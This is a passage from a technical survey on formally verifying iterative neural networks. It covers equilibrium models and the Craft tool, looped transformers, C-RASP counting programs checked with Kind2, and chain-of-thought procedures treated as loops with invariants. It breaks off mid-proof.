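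*Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (Ezra Winston and Zico Kolter, 2020) gives a condition that covers both. Its networks, called monDEQs, use the layer $\text{ReLU}(Wz + Ux + b)$ and require a positive margin $m$, which is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $I - W$. For a single neuron with weight $w$ the margin is $1 - w$, so the four layers in the table have margins of 0.5, 0, −1 and 3. A positive margin guarantees exactly one fixed point for every input, and the weights can be constrained during training to keep the margin positive.

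Repeating the layer may still fail to reach that point, as the last row shows, so monDEQs use a damped step:

$$z_{k+1} = \text{ReLU}\big((1-\alpha)z_k + \alpha(Wz_k + Ux + b)\big)$$

This has the same fixed point and converges when $\alpha$ is small enough. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the last layer takes the values 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 and 0.94 as it converges to 1.

### Why a loop invariant is too weak

If the first neuron starts at 0 and $x$ can be anywhere in $[1,2]$, the settled values $2x$ fill the interval $[2,4]$. An invariant has to hold at every step, so it must include the starting value 0 and values arbitrarily close to 4, which the state approaches when $x = 2$. The smallest closed interval that works is $[0,4]$, which is too wide to prove that the output is at least 1.9, although every settled value is at least 2. A more intricate shape wouldn't help, because it would still have to include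 the state 1, which the neuron reaches after the first step when $x = 1$.

The sufficiency condition also lets us use the fact that the loop has stopped. If $z = 0.5z + x$ holds exactly, then $z = 2x$ and the contract follows. *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (2023) uses this approach for DEQs, representing the settled state with symbols and constraining them with the equilibrium equation. The equation is difficult to solve for a whole set of inputs. Tong Chen and colleagues used a semidefinite solver, which could handle at most 87 neurons.

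### Craft

*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) returns to analysing the iteration but drops the requirement to cover every step. Abstract interpretation runs a program on over-approximated sets of states instead of single states. For a loop, the standard version merges each new set with the earlier ones, which produces an invariant such as $[0,4]$. The paper's tool, Craft, repeatedly applies the step to the current set without merging, until the new set lies inside the old one.

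For the neuron, Craft would start from 3, the settled state for the middle input, $x = 1.5$. A step with any $x$ in $[1,2]$ leads to $[2.5, 3.5]$, and the next leads to $[2.25, 3.75]$. These sets keep growing towards $[2,4]$ and never fit inside their predecessors, so Craft enlarges them. One step from the enlarged set $[1.5, 4.5]$ leads to $[1.75, 4.25]$, which lies inside it, so every settled value must be in $[1.75, 4.25]$.

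To see why, consider a fixed input and an iteration that starts anywhere in $[1.5, 4.5]$. After one step the state is in $[1.75, 4.25]$, and it stays there. The state converges to the fixed point, which must also be in $[1.75, 4.25]$ because that interval is closed. Since there is only one fixed point, the run that starts at 0 converges to it too. The interval $[1.5, 4.5]$ satisfies preservation but not initiation, because 0 is outside it, so the proof uses convergence to a unique fixed point in place of initiation.

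The argument fails if the fixed point is not unique. For example, the layer $\text{ReLU}(2z - 1)$ maps every point in $[0, 0.4]$ to 0, which is a fixed point inside the interval, but the layer has another fixed point at 1, outside the interval.

After the containment check succeeds, Craft keeps applying the step to tighten the set. The neuron's next intervals are $[1.875, 4.125]$ and $[1.9375, 4.0625]$, the second of which is enough to prove that the output is at least 1.9. Each interval still contains every settled value, because a step does not move a fixed point. The lower end approaches 2 but never reaches it, so these steps cannot prove that the output is at least 2.

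In a network with hundreds of neurons, checking that one set lies inside another is itself hard. For zonotopes (a centre plus shared error terms) the exact check is co-NP-complete, and an earlier approximate check takes time that grows with about the sixth power of the number of neurons. Intervals are easy to compare but too imprecise. Craft uses a new kind of set, the CH-Zonotope:

$$\{\,a + A\nu + \text{diag}(b)\,\eta\,\}$$

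Here $a$ is the centre, the entries of $\nu$ and $\eta$ range from −1 to 1, $b$ adds a separate interval for each neuron, and $A$ is an invertible square matrix. Because $A$ is invertible, any error vector can be written as a combination of its columns. Suppose the columns of the outer set are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and an inner set with the same centre has error vectors $(0.5, 0.3)$ and $(0.2, -0.4)$. The first error vector has coefficients 0.4 and 0.1 on the two columns, and the second has −0.1 and 0.3. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 0.5 for the first column and 0.4 for the second. Neither sum exceeds 1, so the outer set contains the inner one. This check is sound but incomplete, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Craft regularly replaces a set that has too many error vectors with a slightly larger one whose matrix is square again.

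### What Craft proved

Müller and colleagues tested robustness on the first 100 test images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Pixel values could change by up to 0.05 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The "not broken" column counts the images on which a gradient attack found no violation, which is the most images any verifier could prove robust.

| Network | Neurons in the state | Correct | Not broken | Proved | Seconds per image |
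|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 40 | 99 | 70 | 36 | 17 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 87 | 99 | 75 | 30 | 16 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 200 | 99 | 80 | 26 | 14 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 648 | 97 | 80 | 68 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 200 | 63 | 36 | 22 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 800 | 55 | 32 | 29 | 41 |

Craft found a set that encloses the fixed points for every image, so when a proof failed, either the set was too loose or the contract was false. The convolutional networks were easier to verify, although they are larger. On the 87-neuron network, the semidefinite method of Chen and colleagues proved the contract for 24 images, taking about 600 seconds per image, while Craft proved it for 30, taking 16 seconds. With changes of only 0.01, the two methods proved almost the same number, 98 and 99, but Craft took 1.4 seconds per image and the older method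 took 1,388.

Each part of the method helped Craft verify more images on the same network. It verified none with plain intervals, none when every set used in a proof had to lie inside the previous one, and nine without the deliberate enlargement.

A larger test used a 100-neuron monDEQ that gives aircraft one of five steering advisories. Craft split the input space into many regions and proved which advisory the network gives on 82.8% of the relevant space. Most of the unproved space lies along the boundaries between advisories, as expected, but a small part lies in the middle of a region where the network always advises a strong right turn.

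### Stopping early

Craft's proofs are about the exact fixed point, which a real run rarely reaches. The example neuron halves its distance to the settled value at each step. That distance starts at no more than 4, so after ten steps it is at most $4/1024$, or about 0.004, and the outputs lie between 1.998 and 3.996. Every settled state therefore satisfies "the output is at least 2", but any stopped run with $x = 1$ violates it. Proving the contract for a stopped run requires first widening the set of settled values by the stopping error.

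Müller and colleagues applied Craft to a short program that computes square roots. For inputs from 16 to 25, the true roots range from 4 to 5. Craft enclosed the exact fixed points in $[3.887, 5.104]$, and allowing for the program's stopping rule widened the interval only to $[3.885, 5.106]$. The standard analysis proved only that the root isn't negative.

Solvers usually stop when the last change was small, but the state can still be far from settled. If each step shrinks distances by a factor $q$, the remaining distance can be up to $1/(1-q)$ times the next change. That is twice the change for $q = 0.5$ and a thousand times the change for $q = 0.999$.

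Rounding moves the fixed point itself. Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, consider a monDEQ whose weights a device stores with fewer bits. If the weight matrix changes by $\|\Delta W\|$, measured by its largest stretching factor, and this is less than the margin $m$, there is still exactly one fixed point, and it moves by at most a fraction

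$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{m - \|\Delta W\|}$$

of its size. If the example neuron's weight of 0.5 becomes 0.6, the settled value moves from $2x$ to $2.5x$. The bound is $0.1/0.4$, or 25%, which is exact here. On a 100-neuron MNIST network with a margin of 0.227, eight-bit weights gave a bound of 18%. With three or four bits the solver no longer converged. With five it did, although the weight change exceeded the margin and the theorem no longer applied.

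### Looped transformers

A looped transformer passes its hidden state through the same block of layers several times before it produces an output. Some use a fixed number of passes, and others stop when the state seems to have settled. A proof in Craft's style would need a guarantee that the loop has exactly one fixed point and converges to it. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a proof of this kind that a trained looped transformer meets a contract.

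Good evidence suggests that many of these models come close to settling. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) often observed fixed points in looped language models, with each layer in the loop approaching its own state. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that different tokens settle after different numbers of passes in the model Huginn. But that paper counts a token as settled once its state changes by less than 2% per pass for the rest of the observed run, so a state that kept growing by 1% per pass would count as settled even though it never settles.

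Some guarantees cover only part of what a proof needs. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) studies a loop that keeps at most a fraction $\rho < 1$ of its old state and adds an update of size at most $B$. The states of size at most $B/(1-\rho)$ form an inductive invariant, by the same argument as for the neuron that keeps half its memory, and the loop has a fixed point among them. The result does not show whether this fixed point is the only one. Even a known fixed point may be unreachable in practice. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that rounding errors push the state away from a fixed point unless it attracts nearby states. For example, $\text{ReLU}(2z - 1)$ has a fixed point at 1, but each step from a nearby state doubles the distance from it.

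*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) presents a looped transformer, FPRM, that has a unique fixed point if its layers are scaled down enough, which training doesn't guarantee. Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival model in *Reasoning on the Simplex*, ran the public version of FPRM on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles. It solved 89% of them but never stopped near a fixed point. One more step would typically have changed the state by about 3%, and always by more than 0.1%. So even if someone proved something about FPRM's fixed points, the proof would have little bearing on the answers it gives.

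In the rival model, the state consists of probabilities for the digit in each cell. Each step maps a closed, bounded, convex set continuously into itself, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point whatever the weights. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is unique or that the iteration converges, so Craft's containment argument doesn't apply. Sudoku's postcondition is easy to state exactly, but the model already violates the contract "every puzzle is solved". It solves 95.1% of the test puzzles, and Daulbaev and colleagues report that on a few puzzles it settles on a stable but wrong grid.

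*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) assumes that each pass through the block multiplies distances near its fixed point by at most $q < 1$, which may not hold for a trained block. Under that assumption, the error from stopping after $T$ passes is at most $q^T$ times the starting distance. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (Borisevich, 2026) handles networks with several fixed points by following a chosen one as the input changes. The method either certifies the computed state or reports that it couldn't, but the certificate applies to one computation and doesn't prove a contract over a set of inputs.

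### Optimisation algorithms

Numerical optimisers also iterate until they settle, and researchers have proofs about runs that stop after a fixed number of steps. *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2024) computes the largest change that one more step could make after $K$ steps, over every problem in a given family. For the example neuron with $K = 10$, the answer would be $2/1024$. This is unrolling again, because the mixed-integer program contains the constraints for all $K$ steps, and finding the worst case is NP-hard in general. *FOMTools* (2026) packages this check as software.

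People write these algorithms. The closest result for a trained algorithm is *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025), which learns step sizes and momentum terms and proves a worst-case limit on the error. However, training only sets these parameters of a known algorithm, and the proof relies on the problems being convex. *Verification of Sequential Convex Programming for Parametric Non-convex Optimization* (2025) verifies an algorithm on non-convex problems, but that algorithm isn't learned.

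## Can a transformer's behaviour be proved for inputs of every length?

Recurrent networks, controllers and equilibrium models carry a fixed-size state between steps, so a verifier can describe each step with a fixed number of variables. A transformer's state is a table that gains a row with each token, and attention can use every row. A snapshot network, which turns each memory into an ordinary input, would therefore need more inputs at every step.

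The solvers for single-pass networks don't help either, because they need one variable for each input number. Bollig defines a feed-forward network by layers of fixed size, so a transformer reading ten tokens is a different network in this sense from the same transformer reading eleven. With a two-letter alphabet, we could check short lengths without a solver, since there are only about a million words of 20 letters and a computer can run the transformer on all of them. But neither method would show anything about words of 21 letters.

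Sometimes a few numbers can replace the table. If attention gives equal weight to every earlier position, its output depends on how many of those positions have some property, not where they are. A program with a few counters can compute the same output, and its state has the same size for every input length. The usual three obligations for an invariant then apply to this program, but the result covers the transformer only if the program behaves the same way.

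### Programs that count

In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate the parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts from two sequences, the tokens and their positions. A "select" operation chooses which positions each position attends to, an "aggregate" operation averages the values at those positions, and elementwise operations correspond to the feed-forward layers. RASP is too permissive to describe real transformers. It lets attention choose positions by any rule and lets the feed-forward layers compute any computable function, as Yang and Chiang point out in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024).

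Their own variant, C-RASP (counting RASP), keeps only operations that they could prove a standard transformer can carry out. A program is a list of rules, and each rule computes a value at every position $i$ of the input. The value is either true or false, or a whole number. True-or-false rules test which letter stands at the position, combine earlier rules with "and" and "not", or compare two counts. Number rules add, subtract and choose between earlier counts, and the central one is

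$$\#[j \le i]\; P(j)$$

the number of positions up to $i$ where $P$ is true. Attention that spreads its weight evenly over a start marker and the first $i$ letters computes this count divided by $i+1$. Since all counts at one position share that denominator, comparing the fractions gives the same answer as comparing the counts.

The standard example recognises balanced brackets. Every closing bracket must match an earlier opening one, so `(())()` is balanced and `())(` is not. In words, the program is:

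- *opens* is the number of opening brackets so far, and *closes* the number of closing ones.
- *bad* is true where *closes* exceeds *opens*.
- *faults* is the number of positions so far where *bad* is true.
- *accept* is true where *faults* is zero and *opens* equals *closes*.

The value of *accept* at the last position decides whether the program accepts the word. For `())(` the rules give:

| Letter | ( | ) | ) | ( |
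|---|---|---|---|---|
| *opens* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *closes* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *bad* | no | no | yes | no |
| *faults* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *accept* | no | yes | no | no |

The totals match at the end, but the program remembers the fault at the third position.

### What counting can and cannot express

In this field, a language is a set of words, and a program expresses a language if it accepts exactly those words. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) worked out whether C-RASP can express each of many languages. It can express majority (more of one letter than of another), balanced brackets, and words made of a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's. It can also nest counts to check that given letters occur in a given order. For example, to find an a followed later by a b, it counts the b's at positions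 where the number of a's so far is at least one.

An extended version of C-RASP adds rules that use positions. One tests the remainder when a position is divided by a fixed number, and another counts only within a fixed distance. With the remainder test, a program can recognise even-length strings of a's, which plain C-RASP cannot.

Even then, programs can't recognise some very simple languages. One is parity, the words with an even number of a's among other letters. A program can count the a's, but it has no operation for testing whether a count is even, and Huang and colleagues proved that no combination of its other operations can perform that test. Another is flip-flop, a model of a memory cell. The letters a and b write a value, e leaves it unchanged, and a word belongs to the language if the last value written was b. Counting would be enough if the writes had to alternate. *On the Ability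 of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) gives the example of a bag of colours: if a colour can only be added when absent and removed when present, comparing the number of additions with the number of removals shows whether the colour is in the bag. In flip-flop, the same value can be written many times in a row, so the totals don't reveal which write came last.

Copying arbitrary text is impossible for a different reason. A count over $N$ positions takes only about $\log N$ bits to store, so a fixed number of counts can't preserve half of a long word exactly.

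These limits closely match what transformers learn in practice. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 languages that finite automata can recognise, using words of up to 50 letters, and tested them on words of 101 to 150. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to the longer words only on the 13 that have programs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a polynomial-time procedure that decides whether any such language has a C-RASP program.

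### From a word to a loop

Nobody had a way to prove things about C-RASP programs automatically until Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, translated them into Lustre. Lustre is a language for embedded systems in which every variable is an endless stream of values, one per tick of a clock. The bracket program becomes:

```
opens  = (0 -> pre(opens))  + (if letter = 0 then 1 else 0);
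closes = (0 -> pre(closes)) + (if letter = 1 then 1 else 0);
bad    = opens < closes;
faults = (0 -> pre(faults)) + (if bad then 1 else 0);
accept = (faults = 0) and (opens = closes);
```

The code 0 stands for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one. `pre(opens)` is the value of *opens* one tick earlier, and `0 ->` supplies a value for the first tick, which has no earlier one. C-RASP defines a count by looking back over the whole word, whereas Lustre updates it from its previous value. The translation therefore turns the program into a loop whose state is three whole numbers.

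Lustre's streams never end, so the full translation uses one extra code to mark the end of a finite word and another to fill every later tick. Further equations check that the stream has this form, and the contract applies only at the end marker. The translated program is at most polynomially larger than the original if the distances in any fixed-distance counts are small.

Jiang and colleagues give the resulting Lustre program to Kind2, a model checker that passes logical queries to SMT solvers. A model checker tries to prove that a condition holds in every state a system can reach. Kind2 can check whether a program accepts every word, whether one program accepts only words that another accepts, and whether two programs accept the same words. If Kind2 finds a violation, it returns a stream of codes that can be decoded into a word for which the condition fails. It may also never finish, because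 no algorithm can settle every such question about C-RASP.

### Two counters or one

Someone might simplify the bracket program by replacing its two counters with one number $d$, which rises by 1 at an opening bracket and falls by 1 at a closing one. Let *dips* be the number of positions so far where $d$ is negative. The new program accepts a word if *dips* and $d$ are both zero at the end. Does it accept the same words as the old one?

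To check this, run both programs on the same letters as one loop. Its state is *opens*, *closes*, *faults*, $d$ and *dips*, all starting at zero. The contract says that at the end of the word either both programs accept or both reject. The invariant is

$$d = \textit{opens} - \textit{closes} \quad\text{and}\quad \textit{dips} = \textit{faults}$$

- **Initiation:** all five numbers are zero, so both equations hold.
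- **Preservation:** an opening bracket adds 1 to $d$ and to *opens*. A closing bracket subtracts 1 from $d$ and adds 1 to *closes*. In both cases the first equation still holds, so the new $d$ is negative exactly when *closes* exceeds *opens*. Therefore *dips* and *faults* either both rise by 1 or both stay the same.
- **Sufficiency:** $d$ is zero exactly when *opens* equals *closes*, and *dips* is zero exactly when *faults* is, so the programs give the same answer.

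The proof examines one step with two possible letters, and it covers words of any length.

The proof depends on the first equation. Without it, a solver would have to consider states that no word produces, such as *opens* = 1, *closes* = 0 and $d = 6$. Both programs reject there, but after one closing bracket the old program accepts, because its counters are equal, while the new one rejects with $d = 5$. Assuming agreement over more steps, as k-induction does, wouldn't help. For any $k$, the programs could start with *opens* = $k$, *closes* = 0 and $d = k + 5$, agree in $k$ consecutive states and disagree in the next. A model checker therefore has to find the first equation or another invariant that excludes such states.

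If the new program had left out *dips* and accepted whenever $d$ ends at zero, the equivalence would be false, and the shortest counterexample would be `)(`.

### Programs found by search

Jiang and colleagues also built a tool that finds C-RASP programs. It starts from an arbitrary program and repeatedly changes one rule at random. It always keeps a change that lowers a penalty for misclassified examples and program size, and sometimes keeps one that raises it, to avoid getting stuck. Each search uses 1,000 example words of up to 100 letters and can try 100,000 changes.

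Kind2 adds proofs to this search. In the minimisation task, the tool receives a correct program and looks for a smaller equivalent one. If Kind2 finds a word on which the two programs differ, the tool adds that word to the examples and searches again. In constrained learning, the tool receives examples and a partial specification, and must find a program that fits all the examples and accepts only words the specification allows.

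They tried both tasks on 18 languages with a limit of 300 seconds. The last column is the combined time for search and proof:

| Language | Minimisation: rounds | Search (s) | Proof (s) | Constrained learning (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | 21 | 27.7 | 41.7 | failed |
| Brackets at most 2 deep (D2) | 27 | 63.9 | 90.8 | 116.7 |
| Brackets at most 3 deep (D3) | 12 | failed | – | failed |
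| Brackets at most 12 deep (D12) | 22 | failed | – | failed |
| a's followed by b's | 11 | 7.7 | 46.8 | 19.1 |
| Equally many a's, b's, c's, in order | 22 | 88.7 | 42.4 | failed |
| Even-length words of a's | 4 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 23.8 |
| Contains "ab" | 6 | 2.2 | 12.5 | 155.4 |
| Majority | 9 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 70.3 |
| Contains a given letter | 6 | 2.2 | 12.5 | 61.6 |
| 2 letters in order (PT-2) | 12 | 9.2 | 29.7 | 145.7 |
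| 3 letters in order (PT-3) | 21 | 91.3 | 46.4 | failed |
| 12 letters in order (PT-12) | 20 | failed | – | failed |
| Only a's (Tomita 1) | 5 | 1.4 | 11.2 | 37.2 |
| "ab" repeated (Tomita 2) | 21 | 33.6 | 58.3 | 116.7 |
| No "aaa" (Tomita 4) | 21 | 50.2 | 52.0 | failed |
| At most four alternating blocks (Tomita 7) | 22 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 297.7 |
| Most frequent successor | 27 | 153.5 | 46.9 | 192.0 |

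Minimisation succeeded on 15 languages and constrained learning on 11. In 11 of the 15 successes, Kind2 took longer than the search.

C-RASP can express D3 with a short program that rejects if *opens* minus *closes* ever leaves the range from 0 to 3, and otherwise accepts if it ends at 0. The tool failed on D3 because it didn't find an equivalent program in time. PT-12 shows why the proofs are worth having. When the tool learned this language from examples alone, its program classified every example correctly, including those held back for testing. But in minimisation, after 20 rounds of counterexamples, the tool still hadn't found a program that Kind2 could prove equivalent to the correct one.

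The proof guarantees the intended behaviour only if the specification is correct. In the paper, the program printed for the language "at least one a" counts b's, and the inequality in the printed majority program is reversed. These may be misprints. But if the tool used the programs as printed, Kind2 proved equivalence to the wrong languages, and it could not detect the errors because it only compares one program with another.

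Four other languages, including parity, have no C-RASP program, and the search got at most 83% of the training examples right on them. Jiang and colleagues also trained transformers on many of the same tasks, which took up to 49 minutes each and often gave worse results. This comparison is probably unfair to transformers, because Huang and colleagues had trained transformers that generalised well on even-length words of a's, while Jiang and colleagues' transformer for that language was right only 69% of the time at the lengths it was trained on.

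### Does the proof reach a transformer?

Jiang and colleagues' tool learns programs from examples and checks them against other programs. It never reads a transformer's weights, so its proofs are about programs. A transformer trained on the same examples may compute something else. Transferring a proof to it would require a faithfulness bound, a proved limit on how far the transformer and the program can differ. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that existing translations from transformers to C-RASP only work for idealised transformers.

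The match between C-RASP and length generalisation doesn't close this gap either. Huang and colleagues proved that if a language has a C-RASP program, transformers trained on words up to half their maximum length will be right at the full length, once the training words are long enough. But the theorem assumes a learner that fits every shorter word perfectly and, among all the transformers that do so, picks one that is nearly the simplest by a particular measure. Ordinary training guarantees neither. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the training words have to be, so it can't certify any particular network.

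A theorem about programs can be enough to prove a negative result. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved that C-RASP is exactly as expressive as transformers that have no position information and round all numbers except the sums inside attention to a fixed precision. So every transformer of this kind, however it was trained, gets some flip-flop word wrong. The equivalence also holds at each depth, with $k$ layers matching $k$ levels of nested counting. A transformer with $k$ layers can recognise words made of $k+2$ alternating blocks of a's and b's, but not those with $k+3$. In their experiments, three-layer transformers scored 100% on five blocks and 37% on six. The theorem proves that every three-layer transformer in this class fails on some word in the six-block task, but the 100% on five blocks is only a test result.

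### Compiling programs into weights

One way to make the transformer agree with the program is to build it from the program. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that does this for RASP. The compiler encodes each "select" operation in an attention matrix and each elementwise operation in a feed-forward layer. Researchers mostly use the compiled networks to test interpretability tools, since they already know which algorithm each network runs. Yang and Chiang note that the compiled network works only up to a maximum input length and that its feed-forward layers only approximate the program's functions, so a proof about the RASP program wouldn't automatically hold for the network.

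C-RASP was designed to avoid both problems. Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program compiles exactly into a transformer with ordinary softmax attention, for inputs of any length. The transformer represents each true-or-false value by the order of a pair of numbers, 1 and −1, and stores each count as a fraction of the position. One could therefore prove the bracket program correct in Kind2, compile it, and have a transformer that provably recognises balanced brackets at every length.

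That proof would assume exact arithmetic. On a real device, counts that differ by 1 become fractions that differ by only $1/(i+1)$, and at some length the device can no longer represent the difference. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that if a transformer rounds every number, including those inside attention, then all attention weights round to zero beyond some length. The method also gives no information about a network that learned its weights from data, because a compiled transformer's weights were effectively chosen by a person.

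### Training networks that can be read as programs

In 2023, Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen trained transformers whose weights could only take forms that correspond to a program. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the main restrictions are that variables are categories instead of arbitrary vectors, and that attention selects positions outright instead of weighting them. After training, one can convert the network into a program that computes the same function.

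The conversion is exact by construction, so a proof about the program would also hold for the trained network. Exact conversion does not show that the network does its task, which such papers check by testing. The restrictions also make the network different in kind from an ordinary transformer. Jiang and colleagues know of no similar restrictions that would produce C-RASP programs, so their translation to Lustre does not apply to these networks in its current form.

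### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from transformers trained in the standard way. Their method has two steps, and only the first comes with a proof.

The first step is to rewrite the transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP with softmax attention. The rewriting is exact if layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by its own spread, can be replaced by a fixed linear operation. The program has a variable for every path through the layers, so its size grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, a one-layer transformer became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer transformer became one of 16,201,616 lines.

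The second step removes parts of the program that make little difference to its output and replaces learned matrices with simple standard ones. For the most-frequent-letter task, pruning reduced both programs to three lines, which average all the letters to get each letter's frequency and then output the letter with the highest score. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the short program matches the transformer's predictions on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. This test allows the two to differ on one input in ten, and a proof about the short program could fail for the transformer on those inputs.

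By this standard, decompilation worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a transformer had generalised to longer inputs, and for 9 of the 14 formal languages. It failed for every transformer that had not generalised. For brackets nested at most four deep, the extracted program follows the same rule as the bracket program but limits the depth: it allows an opening bracket while the difference between openings and closings is below four, a closing bracket while the difference is positive, and the end of the word when the difference is zero. Decompilation failed for the depth-three transformer because replacing its layer normalisation changed its behaviour too much.

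These transformers also learn a separate vector for each position up to a maximum, and cannot process longer inputs. Even if the program and the transformer agreed perfectly up to that maximum, a proof that the program works at all lengths would apply to the transformer only within that limit.

### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

Researchers have been extracting surrogates from recurrent networks for much longer. The usual surrogate is a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads each letter. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) used L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* builds an automaton by querying whether particular words belong to a language. It periodically proposes an automaton and queries whether that automaton is correct. If it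 isn't, L\* receives a word on which the automaton is wrong.

Running a trained network answers the questions about single words, but nobody can say for certain whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all words. Weiss and colleagues compare the automaton with a second approximation built from the network's hidden vectors. Even if the two approximations agree, both may differ from the network.

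Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the contract guide the extraction. The contract is itself an automaton, and the network may accept only words that this automaton accepts. As soon as L\* proposes an automaton, even a crude one, the method compares it with the contract:

1. If the proposed automaton accepts a forbidden word, the method runs the network on that word. If the network accepts it too, this is a real counterexample and the search ends. If not, L\* uses the word to correct its automaton.
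2. If the proposed automaton satisfies the contract, the method draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. If it finds one, L\* again corrects the automaton. Otherwise the method reports that the network meets the contract.

The comparison between the two automata is exact and covers words of every length. Counterexamples are also certain, because the network has actually accepted the word. But a finding that a network meets its contract relies on random samples.

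They tested the method on 138 contracts for 30 networks, with ten minutes for each contract. One alternative was to sample words at random without any automaton. The other was to extract a full automaton first and check it afterwards:

| Method | Contracts refuted | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Words run through the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
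| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Guided by the contract | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Random sampling refuted the most contracts, but a 111-letter counterexample is harder to learn from than a short one. In a second experiment, seven networks had to recognise chains of contact between people, as when tracing an infection. For each network, the guided method found a counterexample with just two people, whom the network wrongly treats as having met.

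The automaton can also help identify errors that may be part of a wider pattern. In one network, the counterexample *abcee* followed a loop in the automaton labelled *abce*. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated those letters up to 100 times before the final *e*, and the network was wrong every time. They found patterns like this for 81 of the 109 counterexamples. The network is proven to fail on each word they tried, but they only conjecture that the pattern continues beyond 100 repetitions.

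A network that passes is guaranteed, with probability at least 99.95%, to violate the contract on fewer than 0.05% of random words. The first check samples about 16,600 words. If 0.05% of words were violations, the chance of finding none in a sample that large would be about 0.025%. However, these percentages refer to the distribution the method samples from, in which long words are rare. If a word ends with probability 1% before each new letter, only about 0.004% of words have more than 1,000 letters, so a network could wrongly accept all of them and still meet the guarantee.

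## What would a proof about a chain-of-thought procedure have to show?

The counting programs and automata in the previous section only read existing text. A chain-of-thought procedure also adds to the text at every step, so a proof about it needs the tools for verifying loops, applied to a state that keeps growing.

### The procedure as a loop

As before, the state $S$ is the text so far, and each step appends a token $M(S)$ until the end token appears. Suppose for now that the procedure always chooses the highest-scoring token, so that the text determines $M(S)$. The contract has a precondition $P$ on the prompt and a postcondition $Q$ on the finished text. Given an invariant $I$, the proof has four parts:

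- **Initiation:** $P(S) \Rightarrow I(S)$. Every allowed prompt satisfies the invariant before the model has written anything.
- **Preservation:** if $I(S)$ holds and $S$ does not end with the end token, then $I(S \oplus M(S))$ holds.
- **Sufficiency:** if $I(S)$ holds and $S$ ends with the end token, then $Q(S)$ holds.
- **Termination:** some whole number $V(S) \ge 0$ falls with every token that the model appends to a text satisfying $I$.

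Initiation and sufficiency are statements about texts, and one can prove them without looking at the network. Preservation and termination depend on its weights.

Because the model can't erase anything, correct lines stay correct, so a proof that uses the invariant "every line so far is correct" only has to deal with the next line. But wrong lines also stay, so this invariant fails for a model that makes mistakes and corrects them later. A proof about such a model needs a weaker invariant, for example that every line is either correct or followed by a correction, and a definition of what counts as a correction.

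In practice, software also stops the model when the text reaches a maximum length $N$. This makes termination trivial to prove, since $N$ minus the current length falls with every token. The hard part is then proving sufficiency, because the proof has to cover texts that the software cut off before the model gave an answer.

### Column addition

Suppose the prompt contains two numbers $a$ and $b$ with $n$ digits each, and the contract requires the answer to be their sum. The model uses the school method and works through the columns from right to left. Number the columns from 0 on the right, and let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the digits in column $k$ and $c_k$ the carry into it, with $c_0 = 0$. For each column, the model writes a digit $r_k$ and the next carry $c_{k+1}$ such that

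$$a_k + b_k + c_k = r_k + 10\,c_{k+1}$$

After $k$ columns, let $R_k$ be the number formed by the digits written so far, and let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers formed by the last $k$ digits of $a$ and $b$. The invariant is

$$R_k + 10^k c_k = A_k + B_k \quad\text{and}\quad c_k \in \{0, 1\}$$

For 478 + 256 it holds after every column:

| Columns done | Column sum | Digit | Carry | $R_k + 10^k c_k$ | $A_k + B_k$ |
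|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 + 6 + 0 = 14 | 4 | 1 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| 2 | 7 + 5 + 1 = 13 | 3 | 1 | 34 + 100 = 134 | 78 + 56 = 134 |
| 3 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 7 | 0 | 734 + 0 = 734 | 478 + 256 = 734 |

The general proof follows the same pattern:

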